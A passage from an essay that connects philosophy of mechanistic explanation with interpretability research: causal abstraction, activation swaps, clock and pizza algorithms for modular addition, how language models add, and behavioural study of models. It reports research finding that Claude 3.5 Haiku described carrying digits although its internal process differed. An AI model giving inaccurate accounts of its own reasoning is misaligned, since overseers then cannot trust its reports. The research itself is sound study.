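They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. Describing Cummins's school-method multiplying machine as adding repeatedly would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation that other explanations should match. But they think the best explanation to give depends on its use, since someone who only wants to steer a network needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

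Williams and colleagues agree with the philosophers Kästner and Crook that the field is looking for what philosophers call mechanistic explanations. One lesson they draw from the philosophy of mechanisms is that behaviour helps researchers find mechanisms. They cite Piccinini and Craver on the value of mechanism sketches, and recommend studying how a network behaves in unusual cases and how it breaks down, as psychologists do with people.

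The second lesson is that researchers should not assume there is one true way to divide up a network. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler patterns. Depending on its settings, it may produce one pattern or several finer ones in its place. Many researchers regard this as a sign that they have not yet found the right division. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that no level is the only real one. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

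This reply works well when one division is simply finer than another. A biologist can describe a nerve cell firing and its ion channels opening without contradiction. The reply is less helpful when two people describe a network at the same level of detail but disagree about what it computes first.

### Swapping activations between two runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. We write the supposed algorithm as a simple causal model, with a variable for each intermediate quantity. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if we can match each variable with its own group of units, such that changing the group has the same effect in the network as changing the variable has in the model.

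Their example is a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*, and that a certain group of units carries *S*. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record those units' activations. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but replace the same units' activations with the recorded ones. If the units carry *S*, then *S* is now 9 instead of 3 while *z* is still 3, so the network should give 9 + 3 = 12. If the network doesn't use these units, it will still give 6. If they already carry the total of all three numbers, it will give 15. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

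A result of 12 doesn't prove the hypothesis. If the units carried *x* + *z* instead, the network would add 4 + 6 = 10 from the second run to 2 from the first, and also get 12. The two hypotheses agree because each number in the second run is 3 larger than in the first. With (4, 7, 9) as the second run, the network should give 14 if the units carry *x* + *y*, 15 if they carry *x* + *z*, and 17 if they carry *y* + *z*.

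So the hypothesis has to hold for every pair of inputs, and researchers also have to find where the network stores *z*. This task has a thousand possible inputs and therefore a million pairs. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. This proportion is called the "interchange intervention accuracy".

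Geiger and colleagues contrast their method with probing, in which researchers train a second program to predict a quantity from a network's activations. A probe might predict *x* + *y* perfectly from units that have no effect on the output. Swapping the activations of those units would reveal this, because the network would still output 6. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes several other techniques within the same framework, including steering, in which researchers shift the activations in a chosen direction.

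Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the adding hypothesis on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They trained it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then searched each layer for a set of directions that carried *x*, *y*, *z* or one of their sums.

Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In between, *x* + *y* did better than *x* + *z* or *y* + *z*. They think this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes *y* it can use *x* but not *z*. But even *x* + *y* was only partly accurate. They concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combining several algorithms, each applied to the inputs it fits.

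This makes the original question harder to answer with a yes or no. A hypothesis can be right about some inputs and wrong about others, and researchers can always improve its accuracy by applying it to fewer inputs. The claim that the network outputs *x* + *y* + *z*, with no steps in between, was perfectly accurate in every layer, but it explains almost nothing.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

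Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the same idea to explain what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two shapes and then two faces, and must judge whether the relation is the same in both pairs. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm works out whether the shapes match (*B*₁) and whether the faces match (*B*₂), then checks whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ have the same value.

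They describe a small, hand-built network in which *B*₁ is easy to find. The numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the two shapes. One unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both units are at 0 when the shapes match, and exactly one is above 0 when they differ. The two units therefore have equal activations exactly when the shapes match, and together they correspond to *B*₁.

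Networks that learn the task from examples are not so tidy. In 2024 Geiger and others could not find groups of units that corresponded to *B*₁ and *B*₂ in a trained network, but they did find them after rotating the activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow two steps. Researchers may first redescribe the activations in terms of new variables, as long as they lose no information, and then match groups of the new variables with the variables of the algorithm. A network *L* implements an algorithm *H* if some such matching makes this true for every relevant change *i*:

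τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here ω(*i*) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to *i*, and τ translates the state of the network into a state of the algorithm. In the adding example, *i* is the swap and ω(*i*) sets *S* to 9. We get 12 whether we make the swap and then translate the result, or change *S* and run the algorithm.

On its own, the algorithm is a functional analysis. Matching it to the network adds the details mechanists say are missing, by locating each step in the network and checking that the steps affect one another as the algorithm specifies. This appears to be what Kaplan and Craver require of a model. If the matching is correct, it seems to turn the functional analysis from a sketch into a mechanistic explanation.

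The account has more trouble with mistakes. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different faces as a match. We would like to say that it follows the algorithm but misrepresents those faces. But a slightly different algorithm with this error built in fits the network perfectly. The calculator with an eight-digit display raised the same problem. Geiger and colleagues suggest we might prefer the first algorithm because it is simpler and likely to predict more, or because the network belongs to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and corrects it. The second reason, at least, depends on something outside the network.

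### Many explanations of one small network

If each network has one ideal explanation, good tests should lead researchers to it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests do, using networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations.

Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. We can compute this in more than one way. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or we can check whether the first is 1 without the second, then whether the second is 1 without the first, and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps.

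The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by removing everything else and checking whether the remaining units still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the steps. Using swaps as the test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

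The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit that still computes XOR after the rest of the network is removed is *sufficient* for the task, but the complete network may not rely on it. A network with spare units may also contain the same algorithm twice, in which case both locations are correct. And XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number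 of functions rose from one to four, but not after that.

But some of the conflict is real, because two different algorithms matched the same network and passed every swap. Williams and colleagues' point about levels can't resolve this, since Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and degree of detail. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can decide the matter, because it seems odd to reject an explanation just for having one more unit than its rival.

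### When the map does the work

A rotation is a simple way to redescribe activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if we allow them all, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that can do the task. The network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some set of activations that leads to it. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite strings of text can.

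These conditions are enough, roughly speaking, because when every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute from it whatever the algorithm would. If every output can also be produced from every layer, the map can then select activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. This resembles Anderson's translation between descriptions and pictures, except that the researchers' analysis does the translating. The translation takes the network no time, so response times could not reveal it.

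Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can learn such maps. They trained a small network to compare two pairs with more than 99% accuracy, then tried to match it with the algorithm that computes *B*₁ and *B*₂. When they used rotations or similar linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which suggested that the two variables were easier to find in earlier layers. This apparent difference between layers disappeared with more flexible maps, which gave an almost perfect match in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a flexible map made the swaps agree with the algorithm more than 80% of the time.

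They repeated the test with language models of between 31 million and 410 million parameters (roughly, weights), which had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave the ball to". The algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses the other person. Only the two larger models could learn the task. But with a flexible map, swaps in models with random weights agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time, whatever the model's size.

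A model that can't do a task isn't using any algorithm to do it, so in these cases the algorithm must have come from the map. Putnam and the philosopher John Searle had given a similar warning long before, arguing that on a lax enough definition of "implement", ordinary objects implement programs that nobody would say they run. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the object's causal structure to match the program's. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that this requirement is not enough, since their matches satisfy it.

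### Which maps should researchers allow?

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction has some justification. Each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues list many studies that found such directions in language models, for tasks from arithmetic to judging whether a review is positive. They know of no large language model that represents a variable of this kind non-linearly.

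Some smaller networks are exceptions, however. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and others trained networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that some stored a symbol's position in the *size* of the activations along a direction. Someone who looked only for a separate direction for each position would miss this. Sutter and colleagues add that even with linear maps, the swaps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself was at the task, so a linear map may also supply part of the answer. They lean towards the view that language models carry information linearly, but admit that they can't justify it formally. Allowing only linear maps also wouldn't do much about the results for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues matched the algorithms' steps with groups of whole units and didn't rotate anything.

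Geiger and colleagues instead accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm *explains* what the network does. We usually want to know how a system will behave in cases we haven't seen. If a child compares shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm, and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we expect her to be able to compare arrows too. A good match between an algorithm and a network should support similar predictions about the network.

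There is some evidence that it can. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers used linear maps to find variables in a language model, and could then predict how the model would do on altered versions of a task. For example, the original task might be to decide whether a price in dollars lies between two others, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Sutter and colleagues' own results also support this. A flexible map they trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with different names.

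But their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers still have to decide how new the test cases should be. Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the flexible maps were to find when they report that even flexible networks could not learn them. This was true of only one of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried for comparing pairs, one that begins by copying the first item. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have worked for that one too.

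Comparing trained networks with untrained ones seems more useful than a fixed rule about maps. Sutter and colleagues found that a complicated map matched their largest language model with the algorithm at every stage of training, whereas simpler maps succeeded only later. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's progress at the task. A map's success is probably evidence about what the network has learned if the map works only after training, but not if it works just as well on random weights. Even a map that works only after training doesn't necessarily show that no other algorithm fits.

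Some people would reply that we don't need a unique explanation, only one that lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this view. It is reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. But two algorithms may give the same output on every input that researchers have tried and different outputs on the next one, and then it matters which is right.

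### Are mechanistic accounts arbitrary too?

Piccinini and Craver expected that committing to parts would rule out arbitrary divisions of a capacity, but the XOR results show that it is not enough. Each of the 159 matches specifies particular units and correctly predicts what happens when we swap their activations. Someone who had found only one match would have had good reason to think it described how the network worked.

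A mechanist can answer that real parts have to meet a higher standard. Craver requires that independent methods detect a part. The usual search for a match between a network and an algorithm is not independent, because researchers train the map between them to make the network's outputs after each swap agree with the algorithm's. With a flexible enough map, the search will succeed whatever the network is like. Researchers would have better evidence if they found a direction without having the algorithm in mind, perhaps by noticing how the activations of different inputs group together, and then showed that it passed the swapping test.

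Psychologists can meet a similar standard without naming parts, as they did with several quite different experiments on Baddeley's phonological loop. In both fields, we have reason to trust a way of dividing up a system when it passes tests that nobody used to construct it. Careless mechanistic accounts are therefore as open to the charge of arbitrariness as careless functional ones.

Evidence about a network's parts can still help show which algorithm it implements. Two algorithms for XOR give the same answers to all four inputs, so answers alone can't distinguish them, but interventions on the units can sometimes rule one out. Similarly, GPT-2 small would give the right total for *x* + *y* + *z* whichever two numbers it added first, so Pîslar and colleagues had to swap activations to find that *x* + *y* describes its middle layers better than *y* + *z* does.

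## Does finding a network's mechanism complete the functional description or correct it?

If functional analyses are mechanism sketches, studying a network's parts should mostly add detail to an analysis we already have. But it might show that the network takes different steps from those in the analysis, or that it has no single method and relies on many partial rules. Arithmetic is a good test case because we know the right answer to every sum, and people have several methods of adding that a network might share.

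### Adding around a circle

The simplest cases are small networks that add modulo *p*, where the count returns to 0 whenever it reaches *p*. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one kind of network does this. They wanted to explain "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.

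They found that the network turns addition into rotation. It places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds their angles. With seven numbers, neighbours are about 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Together these make 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7)

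and outputs the answer with the highest score. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score about 0.62.

With 59 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.994, so a little noise could lead to the wrong choice. Networks avoid this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a circle where each number is 17 places on from the last, the neighbours score only −0.24. Adding up the scores from all the circles makes the right answer stand out much better.

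Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the weights and activations, and by removing particular waves from the network's computations. They also found that the circuit for rotation grows gradually and the network loses its memorised answers only afterwards. So a network can keep giving the same correct answers to its training examples while completely changing how it produces them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training can produce such waves from random weights, which is a different question from how the finished network adds.

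### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues started with little more than a behavioural description, so they had no list of steps to correct. Later researchers studying similar networks had reason to expect rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found rotation, which they call the "clock" method, in a network of the usual design. When they simplified the design, the network learned a different method, the "pizza".

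The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is their midpoint. Modulo 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies in the same direction from the centre as the midpoint between 6 and 3. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

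The design matters because a network has to multiply to use the clock method:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

In the usual design, the network can multiply using its attention mechanism, which controls how much information passes between positions in the input. In the simplified design, Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, and two ordinary units can together compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

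Both methods lead to the same answers but not to the same scores. With *p* = 7 and one circle, the pizza method gives the answer *c* a score of roughly

|cos(π(*a* − *b*)/7)| × cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The clock gives the right answer, 2, a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite and their midpoint is close to the centre. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead over its neighbours falls from 0.34 to 0.08, so a small disturbance could make the network get 6 + 3 wrong while still getting 5 + 4 right.

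Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in networks that added modulo 59. After they isolated one circle in the simplified network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They also measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (nothing else matters) to 1 (the difference is irrelevant). The result was 0.17 for the simplified network and 0.85 for the usual one.

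With only one circle, the simplified network got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. Its other circles make up for this, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

These scores are outputs, so they belong in a full behavioural description. Someone who saw only the chosen answers could not tell whether a network used the clock or the pizza algorithm, just as they could not tell how Cummins's machine multiplies from its answers alone. The scores distinguish the two algorithms, as running times distinguished the methods of multiplication.

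They are still not decisive by themselves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that waves of the clock's kind account for 81% of the variation in artificial data made with the pizza formula, and the reverse is also true. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence against the other. Zhong and colleagues also ran a test that required access to the network's internals. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so a small change to the representation of either should affect the scores in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the simplified network and 33% in the usual one.

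The two methods also leave much unexplained. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, they found sharp changes from one method to the other and some networks that may combine them. By their strict criterion, about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. Even in their example of a clock, the scores varied with the sum of the two numbers, which the formula does not predict.

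### Are the clock and the pizza the same algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us work out a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

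On their account, networks do something similar but less exact. A unit responds to a group of answers close together on its circle. Units on different circles respond to different groups, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and confirm this in networks of several designs.

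They allow that clock and pizza circuits may differ, and compare them to two programs that carry out the same search but store their lists differently. So whether the networks share an algorithm depends on how finely we describe it. Bechtel and Mundale made the same point about hunger in humans and octopuses. The coarse description explains why both kinds of network need several circles, but not why one of them gives a lower score to 6 + 3 than to 5 + 4.

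Several of the same researchers later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that both designs use the same algorithm even in the finer sense, and that a pure clock does not occur naturally. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both designs, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the signals reaching a group of units, and the signals formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza method predicts. They found the same pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

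They also prove that a clock cannot arise under certain conditions, one of which is that each unit in the first layer after attention receives a wave that depends on *a* plus a wave that depends on *b*. Since a clock has to multiply the two, this condition nearly rules one out from the start, and the argument rests mainly on measurements of whether real units meet it. Most do, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some units in the usual design also carry a wave that depends on *a* + *b*, as we would expect from a clock.

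In their own comparisons, the two designs also differed very strongly in how similar the effects of changing *a* and changing *b* were, although not every individual network could be classified by this test. The designs seem to have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but that is not enough to show they compute in the same way.

The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which add modulo 31, give another reason for doubt. Their scores hardly depend on the difference between the two numbers (0.976 to 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' scale), so they clearly don't use the pizza algorithm. They don't necessarily use the clock algorithm either, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks that receive the two numbers side by side initially keep the numbers' positions on the circle separate, which also makes the difference matter much less.

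### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models aren't built just to add, and one could have learned almost any method of addition from its training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features influenced the answer, and for many of the paper's examples they checked the result by changing features in the original model.

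They found two pathways that work at the same time. One estimates the sum roughly, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Together, the two pathways give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

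Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but learned to add by a separate process.

Behaviour might also have revealed the mismatch, though not with this sum, because someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a system with the two pathways if its rough estimate were too low. A sum such as 31 + 52 would be more informative because it has nothing to carry. If the rough estimate were 89 instead of 83, the system would answer 93, the nearest number ending in 3. Frequent errors of exactly ten in such sums would therefore be evidence for the two pathways, although a person could also make the same error by misadding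 the tens.

The model also uses some of the features in many other tasks. The one for adding 6 and 9 is active when the model predicts times in a table of astronomical measurements and dates in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, appeared in 1995, which the model can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit.

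But their account of 36 + 59 is far from complete. They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the cases they published were successes. They took the model's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. Where the substitute failed to match the original model, they filled the gap with "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. These nodes are the kind of placeholder Craver had in mind when he described mechanism sketches.

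### Rotation or rules of thumb?

Other researchers disagree about whether language models have a general method for adding. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides them into those who find algorithms and those who find heuristics, or rules of thumb.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, belong to the first camp. They argue that language models arrange numbers on a helix, like a spiral staircase. If each turn covers ten numbers, those with the same last digit lie directly above one another, and larger numbers sit higher. In the model whose layers they describe, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 use it to choose the answer. At some layers, a helix with only nine parameters matched the model's activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They found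 a helix for the sum in three models and concluded that all three use the clock method.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A helix for the sum is an intermediate quantity, which a model could compute by rotation or by combining the effects of many units that each respond to certain sums. The helix also beats a statistical summary at some layers, but this shows only that it is an economical description and leaves open whether it captures everything relevant.

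Nikankin and colleagues (2024) take the other side in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, holding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They classify individual units by the rules they seem to follow. For example, one unit most strongly promotes the outputs 5, 005 and 05, and they assign it two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for a digit pattern. On this view, the model produces the right answer because many such units promote it at once, each following its own rule. But the ten numbers this unit promotes most also include 948, 891 and 349, which don't obviously fit either rule. So a unit's label can leave out much of what the unit does.

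The two accounts could both be right, because they describe the network at different scales. Nikankin and colleagues classify single units, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the combined activity of whole layers. Many crude rules could add up to an accurate rotation, just as many short straight lines can approximate a circle.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that the model represents the months in a circle, so a natural guess was that it moves six places around this circle, like the small networks that add modulo *p*.

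The guess was wrong. The model first adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by swapping activations between questions. When they put the activations for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they moved activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. The circle of months was present where the model read the word "August", but where the model combined the two numbers, the circle appeared only several layers after the sum.

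Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's units of that type. Switching off these 28 cut the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other units of that type cut it only to 86%.

The 28 units fall into groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Each group computes where the sum falls in its cycle. For a sum of 14, the cycle-2 group represents an even number, the cycle-10 group a last digit of 4, and the cycle-20 group a remainder of 14 when divided by 20. Together the groups narrow down the answer, as remainders do in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. They can't distinguish 14 from 114, because numbers 100 apart are at the same point in all six cycles. This may be why the model sometimes answered 114 after a swap that should have made it answer 14.

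A single unit in these groups looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. For example, one unit responds when an even number and an odd number make an odd total, and another responds when two even numbers make an even total. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two units, the model became more likely to give answers next to the right one, rather than failing on one particular set of sums. The heuristics therefore seem to be parts of a shared method.

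This also fits the two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, because a cycle of 10 gives the last digit and longer cycles give the approximate size. *Close enough?* (2026) reports related evidence from Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict a language model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer follows such waves.

Feucht and colleagues' account has gaps too. They could change the model's answer by altering the waves directly only when they made the waves ten times stronger than usual, which suggests that something else also influences the answer. They may have missed units with longer cycles, and they studied only one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of arithmetic in language models an open problem. For now, the accounts conflict on whether any single method explains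 most of what a model does, but not on whether units follow partial rules or sums lie on circles.

### What happened to the functional analyses

The addition step in Feucht and colleagues' account is the clearest example of research on parts filling in a functional analysis. In their analysis, the model adds the numbers and then converts the total into a month. They can now say which units do most of the adding in one layer and how the adding is split among them. They have not found how the model converts 14 into February, so "convert" is still a placeholder. Piccinini and Craver expect a sketch to become a mechanistic explanation in very much this way.

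Even here, filling in the sketch involved two tasks. Feucht and colleagues broke addition down into finding the sum's place in several cycles, and they identified the units that do this. Cummins would call the breakdown a functional analysis and the identification an account of how the model instantiates it. Someone could learn the breakdown without knowing anything about layer 18.

The two-step analysis also explained some of the model's errors before anyone knew how the model carries out the second step. The model answers 82% of questions about months correctly when the answer is no more than a year ahead, and it does worse with longer gaps. For example, it gives the wrong answer when asked what month is twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues moved the activations from questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30 (10 for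 October plus 20), in 63% of cases. In these cases, we can explain the wrong month by saying that the model adds correctly but makes its mistake when converting the total to a month. The analysis therefore has some explanatory autonomy, but it can't explain why the conversion fails until someone finds out how the model does it.

More often, researchers replaced one functional analysis with another. The simplified network of Zhong and colleagues did not rotate, Llama did not move around the circle of months, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not carry the 1. The sketch thesis needs a qualification in these cases. Adding detail to the story about carrying could never have explained how the model adds 36 and 59, because the model does not carry. Like Watson's scheme for making proteins, the story was wrong and not just incomplete. Piccinini and Craver can allow for false sketches, but then an analysis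 can count as a sketch and still be rejected once the mechanism is found.

These corrections count against autonomy in evidence. People who trusted the model's own explanation, or who reasoned from the shape of its representations, believed the wrong analysis or had good reason to. Researchers corrected the analysis by intervening on the model's activations. Finer behavioural data can sometimes correct an analysis too, as with the pizza network's scores, but nobody would have thought to look for those patterns in the scores without a rival method in mind.

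The corrections do not count against autonomy in explanatory force, because the replacements are also functional analyses. The pizza network gives 6 + 3 a lower score than 5 + 4 because it averages the points for the two numbers, and the midpoint for 6 and 3 lies nearer the centre. This explanation involves no units or weights, and a program without a neural network could use the same method.

Functional analysis would fare worse if Nikankin and colleagues were right about a whole model and the heuristics had no further organisation. Anyone who asked for the model's method of adding would then be wrongly assuming that it had one. We could still list the heuristics, and each would be a simple capacity that helps to produce some answers. But if they only add support to one output or another, the list has very little of the organisation that makes an analysis valuable on Cummins's account. Explaining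 why the model got 36 + 59 right might also barely help us explain why it got 31 + 52 right.

A collection like that would not fit the sketch thesis well either. No part or group of parts would do any carrying, so "carry" would not be a gap that some part could fill. The collection would also weaken autonomy in vocabulary, because researchers would have to take their terms from whatever the units happened to respond to rather than from arithmetic.

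Whether a model is like this depends on how the rules work together, which researchers can't learn by labelling units one at a time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that talk of "the addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism where researchers have found several that interact. The warning is fair, but interaction also distinguishes a method from a collection of rules. Feucht and colleagues' 28 units would have looked like a bag of heuristics to anyone who stopped after describing each one. Their organisation became clear only because someone went on to ask what the units do together.

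## Do behavioural and psychological explanations of language models stand on their own?

Nobody knows in any detail how a language model writes a sonnet, flatters a user or refuses a request. But researchers can study how its outputs change under different conditions, as psychologists studied people's behaviour long before anyone could scan a brain. These experiments can explain a lot, especially why a model does well in one condition and badly in another. They are less reliable as evidence about the process inside the model. Some of the most informative recent studies have tested an idea from psychology by changing a model's activations.

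### Doing psychology on language models

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing language models with the kinds of experiments that psychologists have long used on people. Benchmarks measure how many questions a model gets right, but an experimenter who changes one thing at a time can find out what the model's answers depend on. Hagendorff and colleagues expect this approach to become more valuable as models become more powerful and harder to understand.

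The case of Clever Hans shows how much behavioural experiments can reveal. Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, so he was probably responding to unintentional cues. That explains why he stopped at fourteen, and the investigators discovered it without examining his brain.

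It is harder to know what a psychological test measures when the subject is a language model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) lists several reasons for caution. Many tests depend on cultural assumptions that may not apply to machines. The model may have read the test during training. It also has no life outside the test, whereas a person who says on a questionnaire that she avoids risks can remember avoiding them. The paper recommends combining behavioural experiments with research on the model's internals to explain why models succeed or fail in ways that do or don't resemble people.

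This advice counts against autonomy in evidence but not against autonomy in explanatory force.

### Explaining errors by the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues explain a model's errors by the problem it was trained to solve. They divide this problem into the texts the model learns from, the network's architecture, and the training task, which is to predict the next word.

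They predicted that a model would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even if likelihood had nothing to do with the question. They tested this with simple ciphers such as rot-13, which replaces each letter with the letter thirteen places later, so that "cat" becomes "png". A short program can decode any message in such a cipher. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded one simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely.

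Those figures are out of date, but the pattern persisted in a later model. In 2024 McCoy and the same colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before it answered. It did much better than earlier models, but it still got more answers right, and needed less reasoning to reach them, when the answers were more probable text.

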